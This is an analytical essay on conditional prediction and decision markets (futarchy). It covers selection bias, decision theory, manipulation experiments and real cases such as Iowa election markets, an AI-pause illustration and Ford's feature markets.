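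The proof does not show that decision markets choose badly. Suppose the alternative to flipping the coin is a 45% chance of a prize. If somebody had to choose today, the two traders would give different advice. If the choice can wait for the closing price, both would flip the coin when that price is above the threshold and take the 45% chance when it is below. A market that decides at the close follows the same rule. The traders' disagreement matters only to someone who wants to act before the market closes. Readers of an advisory market on an AI pause are often in that position, because the market may stay open for years.

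### The bronze bull and the bailout

The coin in Dynomight's example has a hidden property that traders may discover. The LessWrong post that calls futarchy a parasite on the organizations it governs argues that traders can also create a bias when nothing about the policy is hidden.

Its main example is a proposal to spend $500 million on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would do slightly more harm than good. But traders might expect the market to approve such a luxury only when the economy is strong. A contract on national welfare given approval would then be mostly a bet on a strong economy.

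With invented numbers, suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 60 in bad, the two are equally likely, and the bull lowers welfare by 2 points either way. Traders think the market will approve it with probability 70% in good times and 30% in bad. They then expect welfare of 86 given approval and 72 given rejection, so the market approves a harmful statue. The post's appendix splits the gap into two parts, which for a policy with the same effect in good and bad times are

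(welfare in good times − welfare in bad times) × [P(good times | approval) − P(good times | rejection)] + effect of the policy.

The first part is 16 points here and the second is −2. The bull would win even with a very weak association, since traders need only put the chance of approval above 52.5% in good times and correspondingly below 47.5% in bad times.

An economic bailout has the opposite problem. If it raises welfare by 5 points, but traders think the market will approve it 70% of the time in bad times and 30% in good times, they expect welfare of 77 given approval and 88 given rejection. The market rejects the helpful policy because approval would be a sign of bad times.

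According to the post, the belief that a bull means good times can start as an arbitrary convention and become self-fulfilling, which economists call a sunspot equilibrium. The convention survives because it is useful to traders. Someone with private news of a coming recession would otherwise have to bet on welfare both with and without the bull, tying up money in one set of bets that will be voided. If she knows that the bull tends to be rejected in recessions, she can put all her money on the bets about welfare without it. Traders who cared only about the bull's true effect would lose money by selling contracts that mostly remain valid in good times.

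The appendix assumes the 70% and 30% rather than deriving them, and if the market decides, they are inconsistent with the prices they produce. If approval trades at 86 and rejection at 72, the market approves the bull in both good and bad times, so approval gives no information about the economy. The convention can last only if the closing prices differ between good and bad times.

That is possible, but unstable. Suppose that each contract pays a cent per point of welfare, and that in good times the approval contract trades at 98 cents and the rejection contract at 60, because traders associate rejection with a recession. A trader who knows that times are good, and has enough money, can buy rejection contracts until their price rises just above 98 cents. The market then rejects the bull, and her contracts are worth 100 cents each. She has the same incentive to promote an underpriced policy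 as Othman and Sandholm's last trader, but the policy she promotes is good rather than bad, and she doesn't have to misstate anything. The post's claim that there is nothing to arbitrage holds only if no trader, or group of traders acting together, can change the decision.

The post makes an exception for cryptocurrency projects. A token's value depends largely on confidence, so a proposal may raise the price just by signaling confidence.

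### A pause that traders take as a bad sign

The bailout case can be adapted to AI policy, at least as an illustration. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or mostly safe. If it is very dangerous, a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 30%. If it is mostly safe, a pause lowers the risk from 6% to 4%. Imposing a pause would therefore lower the overall risk from 23% to 17%.

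If traders expect the market to approve a pause 70% of the time when AI is very dangerous and 30% of the time when it isn't, they will price a catastrophe at 22.2 cents given a pause and 16.2 cents given none, so the market rejects the pause. If traders then expect it always to reject a pause, rejection is no longer a sign of safety, and the price given no pause rises to 23 cents, above the price given a pause. The market would now approve the pause, so these beliefs can't last either.

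A more pessimistic belief could last indefinitely. If traders think that an approved pause would mean at least a 74% chance that AI is very dangerous, they will price the contract on a catastrophe given a pause above 23 cents, and the market will reject the pause every time. They might reason that the market would approve a pause only if many other traders had seen something frightening. Because the market never approves a pause, all bets on what would follow one are void, and nobody loses money by being wrong. A rich trader could end this by selling the contract until the market approved the pause, but she would have to be confident that the other traders had seen nothing frightening.

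The post argues that this bias is worst when information about the state of the world is scattered among many people, which is when a market should be most useful, and that when everyone agrees about the state of the world, a decision market works better but is hardly necessary. This conflates knowledge of the state of the world with knowledge of a policy's effects. Traders could agree on how dangerous AI is and still have scattered knowledge about whether a pause would reduce the danger. An ordinary market on the risk of a catastrophe, run alongside the conditional ones, might help separate the two kinds of knowledge. Traders with alarming news could bet on it there without guessing whether a pause will happen, and approval of a pause would then reveal less about the danger.

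### Whether a decision needs causal probabilities

Hanson also responds by questioning whether decision makers need causal probabilities at all. Philosophers disagree about this. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected value given that the agent chooses it, while causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects.

The standard case in which evidential and causal decision theory conflict is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected her to take only that box, and nothing if it expected her to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. Evidential decision theory recommends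 taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the open box adds $1,000 whatever they are.

Conditional markets on the agent's winnings would trade at $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so an agent who followed the prices would take one box. Hanson pointed out the connection between selection bias and Newcomb's problem in his 2002 slides, and Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. Other simple methods also implement it. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) proves this for an agent who chooses whatever has worked well before.

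*Prediction Markets are Confounded* limits its conclusion, that conditional prices are the wrong numbers, to people who accept causal decision theory. Someone who accepts evidential decision theory could still defend using those prices.

That reply is unattractive in the bailout case, because a government that rejects a helpful bailout on the grounds that approval would be a bad sign does nothing to prevent the recession. The philosopher David Lewis made this kind of complaint in 1981, when he accused evidential decision theory of an irrational policy of "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves the point, since some rival theories also recommend taking one box. The post about the bull similarly argues that, whatever one would do in Newcomb's problem, a country that adopts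 policies for their effects will do better than one that adopts policies associated with good times.

Some philosophers think that even people who lean towards the causal theory should often follow the evidential one. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, argues that an altruist who is unsure which theory is correct should hedge by giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. Applied mechanically to the bronze bull, this argument gives an odd result. The bull is worth +14 points on the evidential reading of the prices and −2 on the causal one, so a government that gave the evidential theory only a 20% chance of being correct would still build it, for an expected gain of 1.2 points.

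When Dynomight asked whether Hanson was claiming that market prices converge to causal probabilities, Hanson replied that he took no position on whether decisions need causal or evidential probabilities. He claimed that trades and decisions should use the same kind. He said that prices will converge to whichever kind wins the most bets, and that decision makers should use that kind too.

Traders win bets by estimating P(Y | A), but that probability depends on what they know, and a decision maker may know something different. An evidential decision theorist takes account of everything she knows, including her own reasons for choosing, before she asks what her choice would reveal. Suppose a minister in the earlier example with 20,000 worlds is considering a pause now, as a precaution, before anyone knows whether the danger will become plain. The market's price given a pause is high mostly because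 traders expect governments to pause after a scare, and she knows she hasn't had one. Her pause would therefore be no evidence of danger, so on either theory she should compare a 9.6% risk with a 15.5% risk and ignore the market's prices of 21.4 and 10.4 cents.

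## Experiments with conditional and decision markets

The arguments about selection bias and dishonest trading assume rational traders, and several researchers and bloggers have checked how real traders behave. The simplest experiment began in 2025, when Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a market.

### A market in two coins

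Bailey opened one market on each of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Traders learn which kind it is 24 hours before the markets close. Whichever coin then has the higher closing price gets flipped. Contracts on that coin pay $1 for heads, and all bets on the other coin are void. (Manifold users trade in the site's own currency, but dollars make the arithmetic easier to follow.)

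Anyone who had to pick a coin before the reveal should pick A, by one point. But consider a trader who buys a contract on B for a price p. If B always lands heads, its price jumps after the reveal, B gets flipped and she gains 1 − p. If B always lands tails, its price collapses, A gets flipped and she gets her money back. Her expected profit is

0.59 × (1 − p),

which is positive at any price below $1, so B's price should approach $1. A's price should stay at 60 cents, because the reveal says nothing about A.

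The traders behaved much as this predicts. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a post from the site's newsletter, reports that they fairly quickly pushed B to 90%. Another user opened derivative markets on the two coins to try to fix the discrepancy, but it remained.

A price of 90 cents still leaves an expected profit of 5.9 cents for anyone sure that the better coin will win. Traders may not have been sure. In his analysis on Overcoming Bias, Hanson allows for a chance α that the wrong coin has the higher price at the close, whatever the reveal shows. The break-even price for B is then

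0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α].

This gives 99 cents if α is 1% and 90 cents if α is about 14%. Traders might also have had better uses for their currency than waiting for a small gain.

Dynomight acknowledged that the closing prices did reflect causal probabilities. By the close, everyone knew what coin B was, so no new information could emerge between the price and the decision.

Bailey's market tests confounding, since the nature of coin B affects both which coin gets flipped and how it lands, which produces bias without anyone lying. But it is a single market with a deliberately transparent design, and it shows only that traders account for selection when the rules make it explicit.

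The newsletter post objects that the set-up is artificial, because real traders never know the exact odds and real candidates don't reveal their plans just before the vote. The first point is weak because the bias would exist even if nobody knew the odds. Knowing them lets an observer see how large it is. The second point is stronger for elections than for AI policy, where a near-miss or a bad test result may well come to light shortly before a government or a lab decides.

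### A closing date that nobody knows

Dynomight then described a variant in which the bias can last until the markets close. The coins are the same, but every day somebody draws a whole number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the markets close immediately. If it is 2, traders learn what coin B is. Any other number changes nothing. The markets are therefore as likely to close before the reveal as after it.

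Suppose B has the higher price before the reveal. A trader who buys a contract on B then faces these possibilities.

| What happens first | Chance | Coin flipped | What she receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The markets close | 50% | B | $1 with probability 59% |
| Traders learn that B always lands heads | 29.5% | B | $1 |
| Traders learn that B always lands tails | 20.5% | A | Her money back |

Her bet stands 79.5% of the time and pays out 59% of the time, so she should pay up to 74 cents. That is well above A's 60 cents, which confirms that B will have the higher price. If the markets close before the reveal, B gets flipped even though A is the better coin.

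With these odds, the mistake reduces the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But if B had just a 43% chance of always landing heads, the same calculation would put its price slightly above 60 cents, and closing the market early would reduce the chance of heads by 17 points.

Hanson agrees that both markets produce badly biased prices and that acting on a naive reading of them would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to news that arrives between the price and the decision. For the variant, he again proposes a separate market just before each possible decision, with coin A, coin B and "wait" as the options. Bets on B in Monday's market would stand only if somebody flipped B on Monday, so a reveal on Tuesday couldn't affect them, and B would be worth 59 cents.

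Someone who can always choose the third option, "wait", until the reveal gets heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or 83.6%, so "wait" should win easily. Bailey's two prices did not show this. But if "wait" wins every day until the reveal, all the earlier bets on the coins are void, and traders have little reason to price them carefully. Hanson calculates prices for the two biased markets, but he gives neither a calculation nor an experiment for this proposal.

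### Rock, paper, scissors

Manifold users also used a decision market to play rock-paper-scissors against another user, Tumbles. In each round, Tumbles secretly committed to a move, then opened a market on each of the three replies. The reply with the highest price at 4:20 pm became the traders' move, and bets on the other two were void. Bets on the chosen reply paid out if the traders went on to win the best-of-seven match, which they did, 4–3.

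This result is very weak evidence about decision markets. A player who picks moves at random wins half of all such matches, and 4–3 is the narrowest possible win. The contracts also paid according to the outcome of the whole match, so each price reflected both the merits of one move and the traders' chances in every later round.

One trader in the match, Tumbles, had a stake in the decision. He knew his own move and could bet on the replies until 12 hours before each round ended. One match can't show whether his bets misled the other traders, helped them or made no difference. According to the newsletter post, the match isn't a meaningful test of futarchy.

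### Traders who know the answer

*Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) tested Othman and Sandholm's prediction that traders who don't care about a decision will still distort it to earn more. Participants traded on two urns, each holding 100 balls, and knew exactly how many in each urn were black, which was either 32 or 68. A computer, playing a decision maker who wanted a black ball, then chose an urn and drew one ball.

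The first experiment had 398 participants, recruited through Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk. Each traded alone against an automated market maker for eight rounds, under one of four rules:

- The computer drew from both urns, so no bets were void.
- It chose an urn by tossing a fair coin.
- It chose the urn with the higher price.
- It chose at random, but favoured the urn with the higher price, and more strongly when the gap was larger.

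Under the last two rules, a trader could sometimes earn more by steering the computer to the worse urn. In those situations, the combined pricing error for the two urns was about 6 points higher than the roughly 33 points when the computer drew from both. The rules made no significant difference when steering was unprofitable, so some participants did misreport what they knew to earn more money.

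The effect on decisions was small. The worse urn ended up with the higher price 21.8% of the time when prices determined which urn the computer drew from, compared with 18.9% when a coin toss did and 17.4% when the computer drew from both. The last two rates are surprisingly high, given that these participants had no reason to lie, knew the right prices and had passed a test that eliminated nearly half of all applicants. Confusion or carelessness caused far more wrong rankings than manipulation did. Participants also had very little money at stake, earning $2.49 on average with a standard deviation of about 50 cents.

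In the second experiment, 186 participants traded in pairs while a clock counted down to the close. Teschner and colleagues compared only the coin toss and the higher-price rule, found no significant difference between the two, and concluded that a second trader eliminates manipulation.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Where manipulation could be profitable, the estimated effect of letting the price determine the decision was −0.6 points, with a standard error of 5.0. The true effect could easily be between about −10 and +9 points, which includes the 6 points from the first experiment. The second experiment had only 283 usable pairs of markets of this kind, against 1,548 in the first. A second trader may well deter manipulation, since she can undo it, but this experiment was too small to show that she does.

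Neither experiment tests confounding, because the traders knew everything that mattered about the urns. Participants cared which urn the computer chose only because it affected their trading profits.

### Traders who want a particular policy

An AI company that would lose billions of dollars from a pause has a much stronger motive to manipulate prices than the participants in the urn experiments had. Deck, Lin and Porter (2013), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, studied traders with a stake in what observers would do. According to the summary in Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, forecasters watched a market without trading in it and then made costly investments. Prices in markets without manipulators were imperfect but informative enough to improve the forecasts. When manipulators took part, prices carried no information,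 and inexperienced forecasters made forecasts that were negatively correlated with the truth.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment, Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter paid some traders extra according to the median price in the market, and found that these traders couldn't make prices less accurate.

Choo and colleagues studied how decision makers respond when they suspect manipulation. They ran 14 sessions at the University of Exeter, with eight traders and four managers in each. One of three states of the world was true, and each trader knew of one state that was false. Nobody could identify the true state alone, but the traders' combined information was enough. For two minutes, the traders traded three assets, each of which paid out only if its state was true. The managers saw every transaction price and then voted for one of three policies or the status quo. The policy that matched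 the true state earned each manager 400 units, either of the others cost her 400, and the status quo earned her 100.

In some rounds, two of the eight traders were manipulators, who earned 1,000 units if the managers adopted a policy that the manipulators knew was wrong. In half of the sessions, the experimenters announced each round whether manipulators were present. In the other half, everyone except the manipulators knew only that there was a 50% chance of this.

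| Manipulators present | Announced | True state had the highest price | Managers voted with the highest price | Managers adopted the right policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| No | No | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| Yes | Yes | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| Yes | No | 68% | 58% | 43% |

The second row shows the harm from suspicion alone, because the prices were as reliable as in the first row but the managers trusted them less. Their votes were worth 237 units on average, whereas following the highest price would have earned them 374.

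When manipulators were present, the prices were less reliable but still useful. The managers used them so badly that their votes were worth less than the 100 units they could have earned by always choosing the status quo. Many voted against the policy with the highest price, even though it was the right one about 70% of the time. The manipulators earned more than 600 units on average, compared with 250 if they had done nothing and the managers had adopted the right policy.

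These results cast doubt on the common reply that manipulators just provide money for better-informed traders to win. Even if prices stay accurate despite manipulation, the officials meant to use them may not believe them. An advisory market on an AI pause would have this problem from the start, because everyone would know which companies a pause would hurt.

Choo and colleagues' experiment tests manipulation by traders with a stake in the decision, but its markets were not conditional. The assets paid out according to the state of the world, whichever policy the managers chose, so misleading trades always cost money. In a conditional market, a trader who pushes down a policy's price gets her money back if the policy is then rejected. Teschner and colleagues cite one study of conditional markets that included traders with a stake in the decision, by Gimpel and Teschner in 2013, and report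 that it also found evidence of manipulation.

### Five points for two dollars

Laboratory markets last minutes, which may not give other traders enough time to correct a distorted price. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested price manipulation in 817 ordinary markets on Manifold, many of them about AI. They picked markets at random and pushed the price up by 5 points, pushed it down by 5 points, or made no trades, then watched what other traders did.

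Relative to where it started, the average price was therefore about 10 points higher in the first group than in the second. Other traders narrowed the gap to 7.5 points after a week, but it was still 6.9 points after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Earlier writers had generally thought such effects disappear quickly. The economist Colin Camerer, for instance, had placed large bets on racehorses, cancelled them minutes later, and found that the odds recovered within about 20 minutes.

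Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. Within a week, traders undid 33% of the price change in markets with an above-median number of traders and 17% in the others. They undid 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question and 23% where it didn't, although that difference was only marginally significant. A trader who can look up an independent forecast has less reason to assume that an unusual price reflects new information.

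The manipulation was also cheap. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, then worth $2, to move by 5 points. They later repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, moving each price by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. Prices recovered somewhat faster, but the effect was still visible on all six days for which they had data from every market.

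The researchers had no stake in any decision and their trades carried no information, so the experiment measures how long the effect of manipulation would last, not how often people attempt it. None of the markets was conditional on a policy. There are two reasons to expect markets on AI policy to recover more slowly from manipulation. First, Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets that wouldn't resolve by the end of 2025, and they note that very long-running markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. Second, the less likely a pause is, the less a trader expects to earn by correcting a price conditional on it.

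### Choosing grants and studies by price

Some organizations have used market prices to allocate real money. In 2025 the blockchain network Optimism ran a contest between a decision market and its Grants Council. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, each picked five projects to receive 100,000 of the network's tokens, with the goal of attracting deposits of crypto assets. Forecasters traded with play money, and Optimism promised real tokens to the best forecasters.

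After about three months, deposits had grown more in the market's projects than in the Council's. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* attributes the difference to one outlier, a project the Council had ranked just below its cut-off. In Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a critic from the Council's side complained that the actual gain of about $30 million differed from the forecast by a factor of ten, and that growth in deposits is a poor measure of whether a grant was well spent.

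The contest also couldn't show which grants did the most good. Forecasters estimated how much each project would grow with a grant, but not how much it would grow without one. Suppose one project would gain $20 million without a grant and $21 million with one, while another would gain nothing without a grant and $5 million with one. The market should rank the first project higher, although the second grant adds five times as much. Even if every price were a perfect causal probability, this problem would remain, because estimating a grant's effect requires a forecast without the grant as well as one with it. Optimism's analysts treat the effect of the grants as a separate question from which projects grew.

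*AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes a similar plan for choosing research projects in MARS, an AI safety programme. Traders bet on several yes-or-no measures of each project's success. The project with the higher average price always wins, so traders here also have an incentive to overprice the second-best project.

The most careful real-money trial used a decision market to choose which scientific studies to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on whether 41 published findings would replicate. They promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the remaining 17.

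The random draw gave every study some chance of selection, as Chen and colleagues' theorem requires. A study in the middle group had a 2 in 17 chance, so Holzmeister and colleagues multiplied the payments on it by 8.5.

Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 10 replicated, compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest. Neither of the 2 studies chosen at random did. Holzmeister and colleagues call the link between price and result only suggestive by the strict standard they had set in advance. The trial shows that a sponsor can run a decision market with scaled payments and get informative prices. It doesn't test confounding, because choosing a study to replicate doesn't affect whether its finding is true, and nobody ran the same market without the random draw to see whether traders would have behaved differently.

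### Randomized against price-driven decisions

Teschner and colleagues' first experiment directly compares a partly random decision rule with one that always picks the option with the higher price. The partly random rule was meant to discourage manipulation, but participants distorted prices just as much under it. The computer also chose the worse urn 40.2% of the time under that rule, against 21.8% when it followed the prices. Teschner and colleagues conclude that randomizing does more harm than good.

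The experiment is a poor test of the theory for two reasons. It voided bets on the rejected urn but, as described, didn't pay more for bets on an urn that was unlikely to be chosen, and Chen and colleagues' guarantee depends on those larger payments. The decision rule was also far more random than it needed to be. The error rates imply that the computer went against the prices about a third of the time. If it had done so 5% of the time, with the same prices, it would have chosen the worse urn in about 24% of cases.

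Wang and Pfeiffer made a similar comparison with three software agents that reported in turn. The decisions were about equally good whether the option with the highest forecast was always chosen or the choice was partly random. The agents earned similar amounts when the choice was partly random, but the first to report earned much more than the others when the option with the highest forecast was always chosen.

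Both comparisons concern honesty. No known experiment has compared randomized decisions with price-driven ones when a hidden circumstance affects both the choice and the outcome, though Hanson and others have said that prices conditional on random decisions would be free of selection bias.

Such an experiment would be easy to build from the two urns. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines whether both urns hold 68 black balls or both hold 32. A decision maker who sees the coin draws from urn A 20% of the time when the urns hold 68 black balls and 80% of the time when they hold 32. The urns are always equally good, and each offers a 50% chance of black overall. Rational traders who can't see the coin should still price black at 39 cents given a draw from A and 61 cents given a draw from B. If the decision maker picks the urn at random instead, both prices should be 50 cents. Running both versions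 would show how much people's prices reflect selection bias when nobody has pointed it out to them.

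## The record of conditional markets on elections, war and company decisions

The coins and urns in the experiments had known odds, so researchers could tell which prices were biased. With real markets, nobody knows how a different presidential candidate would have done or what would have happened without a war. Their records show what traders expected and what advice people drew from the prices, but an observer has to work out what else could explain those prices.

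### Bob Dole and his rivals

In early 1996, traders on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange at the University of Iowa, could bet on how each possible Republican nominee would do against President Clinton. Berg and Rietz (2003) used these prices to argue in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* that the party had picked a weak candidate.

Each candidate had a pair of contracts. If the Republicans nominated Bob Dole, one contract paid $1 times his share of the two-party vote, and the other paid $1 times the Democrat's share. If they nominated somebody else, both expired worthless, with no refund. The contracts therefore resembled the four assets on Hanson's 1996 web page, and the conditional forecast is again a ratio of prices. The two prices add up to the probability of Dole's nomination, and dividing the first contract's price by that sum gives his expected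 share of the vote if nominated.

Between 4 February and 13 March, traders exchanged nearly 9,000 contracts. On average, the prices implied that Dole would lose to Clinton by 5.2 points and that the other Republicans would beat Clinton by 0.9. Throughout the period, at least one alternative looked stronger than Dole. Dole won the nomination and lost the election by 9.2 points. Berg and Rietz conclude that Republican voters and donors could have used the prices to back another candidate. They also suggest that parties could abandon primaries and let conditional markets pick the most viable candidate.

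The prices have other possible explanations. By 6 March, Dole had a better than 90% chance of the nomination. Anyone else would have needed something remarkable to win it, such as a surge of enthusiasm for a rival or the late entry of a popular figure like General Colin Powell. Either would also have meant better chances for the nominee in November. Berg and Rietz count it against Dole that prices still favoured an unnamed "other" Republican over Clinton even after the main rivals had dropped out. But selection bias should have been strongest at that point.

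Another explanation is that small pricing errors can greatly change the forecasts for unlikely nominees. Suppose Dole's two contracts trade at 42.7 and 47.3 cents, and an unlikely rival's at 2.1 and 1.9. These prices imply that Dole would trail Clinton by 5 points and that the rival would lead him by 5. If the first price in each pair is 0.2 cents too high and the second 0.2 cents too low, correcting them changes Dole's margin by less than half a point but turns the rival's 5-point lead into a 5-point deficit. Berg and Rietz acknowledge that forecasts for unlikely nominees can be unstable for this reason.

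No contract paid according to Powell's vote share, so they instead compared the price of a bet that his name would go before the Republican convention with the price of a bet that Clinton would win the election. Over about four and a half months, the two prices tended to move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.60. This might be because Powell was more likely to run when Clinton looked weak. The best evidence that his candidacy affected Clinton's chances comes from 8 November 1995, when Powell announced that he wouldn't run and Clinton's price rose sharply. If Powell's reasons had nothing to do with Clinton's prospects, that rise reflects how much traders thought his candidacy would have hurt Clinton's chances. The estimated effect over the whole period is small, with Clinton's chance of winning falling by only about 0.04 points for each 1-point rise in the chance that Powell's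 name would go forward.

### What a comeback reveals

The Iowa exchange ran similar contracts on the Democratic nomination in 2004. *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) gives the closing prices for 29 January, including those for these three candidates.

| Nominee | Price of Democratic share | Price of Republican share | Chance of nomination | Expected Democratic share if nominated |
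|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Kerry | 34.4 cents | 34.2 cents | 68.6% | 50.1% |
| John Edwards | 8.2 cents | 6.6 cents | 14.8% | 55.4% |
| Howard Dean | 4.0 cents | 4.7 cents | 8.7% | 46.0% |

Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn against concluding that Democrats who wanted to win in November should nominate Edwards. He was behind, so he would probably have won the nomination only if he campaigned very well or the public warmed to his message about inequality. Either would also have helped him in the general election.

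An example with invented numbers shows that this could explain his whole advantage. Suppose his message had a 20% chance of catching on. If it did, he had a 60% chance of the nomination and would get 57% of the vote in November. If it didn't, he had a 3.5% chance of the nomination and would get 48.5%. His overall chance of the nomination is then 14.8%, and his expected vote share if nominated is 55.4%, as in the table. But if the party had made him the nominee in January, his expected share would have been 50.2%, almost the same as Kerry's figure.

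The prices fit both this explanation and one in which Edwards really was 5 points stronger. The election couldn't show which was right, because the party nominated Kerry.

### President Bush and the stock market

Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried to separate cause from correlation, using the stock market's response to the 2004 election. That year, the S&P 500 rose and fell with the price of a contract on President Bush's re-election. Taken at face value, this correlation implied that a Bush victory would raise share prices by about 20%, and some commentators drew that conclusion.

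But good economic news helps both share prices and a sitting president. Three weeks before the vote, a disappointing employment report immediately lowered the price of Bush's contract by 1.5 points and share prices by about 0.5%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz therefore looked for instruments, meaning events that changed Bush's chances without otherwise affecting the economy.

The third presidential debate was one possible test of how a Bush victory would affect share prices. In the three hours covering the debate and its immediate aftermath, Bush's contract fell by 3 points, while share prices rose by 0.1%. After allowing for ordinary fluctuations in share prices, these movements imply an effect between −9.3% and +2.7%, which rules out one of 20%.

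Price changes on election day gave more precise estimates. In the afternoon, leaked exit polls favoured Kerry. Bush's contract fell from 55 to 30 cents and share prices fell by 1%, which implies that a Bush victory would raise share prices by 4% (1% divided by 0.25) relative to a Kerry victory. That evening, the vote count contradicted the polls. Bush's contract rose from 30 to over 90 cents and share prices rose by about 1.5%, which implies an effect of about 2.5%.

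So the simple correlation was at least five times too large. Even the better estimates rest on an assumption, because the same votes also decided who would control Congress, and that may have caused some of the rise in share prices.

### Five contracts in place of one

A party has to choose its nominee before election night, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggested asking traders about a hypothetical instrument, such as a scandal that hurt Edwards's main rival. If the scandal made Edwards more likely to be the nominee without changing how he would do in November, his performance after it would be better evidence of his true strength.

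Their method needs five contracts. To continue the invented example, suppose a scandal has a 5% chance. It would raise Edwards's chance of the nomination to 90% if his message had caught on and to 52.5% if it hadn't. Traders would then set these prices:

| What the contract pays | Price |
|---|---|
| $1 if Edwards wins the nomination | 14.8 cents |
| $1 if there is a scandal | 5 cents |
| $1 if there is a scandal and Edwards wins the nomination | 3 cents |
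| $1 times the Democratic vote share if Edwards wins the nomination | 8.2 cents |
| The same, but only if there is also a scandal | 1.53 cents |

Dividing the third price by the second gives Edwards a 60% chance of the nomination after a scandal, up 45.2 points from before. Dividing the last price by the second gives the vote-share contract a value of 30.6 cents after a scandal, up 22.4 cents. Dividing the 22.4-cent increase by the 45.2-point increase gives 49.6%, which is Edwards's expected vote share in the cases where he would be nominated only because of the scandal.

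The estimate is far closer to the true 50.2% than the simple conditional forecast of 55.4% is. It is slightly low because a scandal would matter most where his message had not caught on. As Wolfers and Zitzewitz note, the method measures the effect only in cases where the instrument changes whether the condition is met, and a different instrument could give a different estimate.

They also doubted that many people would have a reason to trade such contracts, and noted that traders are bad at pricing unlikely events. The method magnifies small errors, so manipulating it could be very profitable. In the example, overpricing the last contract by a tenth of a cent raises the estimate by 4.4 points, almost enough to restore the original bias. A scandal might also damage every Democrat, and then the scandal would no longer isolate the effect of choosing Edwards.

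### Markets on war

There is less evidence on war. In 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, Wolfers, Zitzewitz and the economist Andrew Leigh estimated its effects by comparing the price of a contract on Saddam Hussein's fate with the prices of financial assets. As with Bush and the stock market, the same news may move both prices. An intelligence report that Iraq was more dangerous than people thought could make an invasion more likely and also raise the price of oil, even if no invasion followed. A clean instrument is harder to find for war, because much of the news that changes the chance of a war is also about the threat that might cause it.

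The US defence research agency DARPA planned the Policy Analysis Market, an exchange with contracts on specific events and on the outcomes of particular policies, but it never opened. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that the few comparable contracts on the commercial exchange Tradesports, such as one on whether there would be a Palestinian state by 2005, were not very successful. Traders preferred subjects with more entertainment value.

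### Ford's car features

A company can run conditional markets on much smaller decisions. In 2010 the car maker Ford asked employees to bet on whether possible new features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would attract enough interest from a focus group at a given price. A contract paid $1 if the feature attracted the required level of interest. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) analysed nearly 6,000 trades from the first 15 days of 48 of these markets.

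Features priced above about 70 cents did roughly as well as their prices implied, but cheaper ones did far worse. Contracts at the starting price of 50 cents paid out about 24 cents less than that on average. Features with lukewarm support among employees apparently never reached the required level.

Some critics of futarchy take this as evidence of selection bias. They think employees assumed that Ford would pay to test a feature only if managers knew something good about it, so even a silly idea deserved a fairly high price conditional on being tested.

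However, that belief alone wouldn't make the prices wrong. If managers did test only the features with hidden merit, features priced at 40 cents would succeed about 40% of the time when tested. Selection bias makes a conditional price a poor guide to what would happen if Ford tested every feature, but it doesn't make the price too high for the features Ford does test. If those features consistently succeeded less often than their prices implied, employees were too optimistic, perhaps because they overestimated what managers knew.

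A simpler explanation is that the records were misleading. In the 2013 draft, Cowgill and Zitzewitz wrote that Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group. They corrected this in the published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), after Ford told them that customers never saw some of the features and that the bets on those may have been void rather than lost. If the data listed a void bet as paying nothing, a price of 40 cents would look 40 cents too high, whatever traders believed about managers. The published abstract mentions optimism bias only at Google, while the draft had also named Ford.

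Ford's use of the prices fits this explanation. Needle (2011) reported in *Ford Taps Cloud-Based Prediction Market* that the company stopped work on the vacuum cleaner after it drew weak interest in the market, and dropped a bicycle carrier for a similar reason. If Ford also skipped focus groups for unpopular features, the low-priced contracts would be the ones without a real result.

Ford could have checked directly whether low prices were accurate by testing a few of the features it rejected, since a focus group doesn't change how much customers want a vacuum cleaner. Instead, after about two weeks, the company began paying traders according to the market's own final prices, which rewarded them for guessing one another's opinions.

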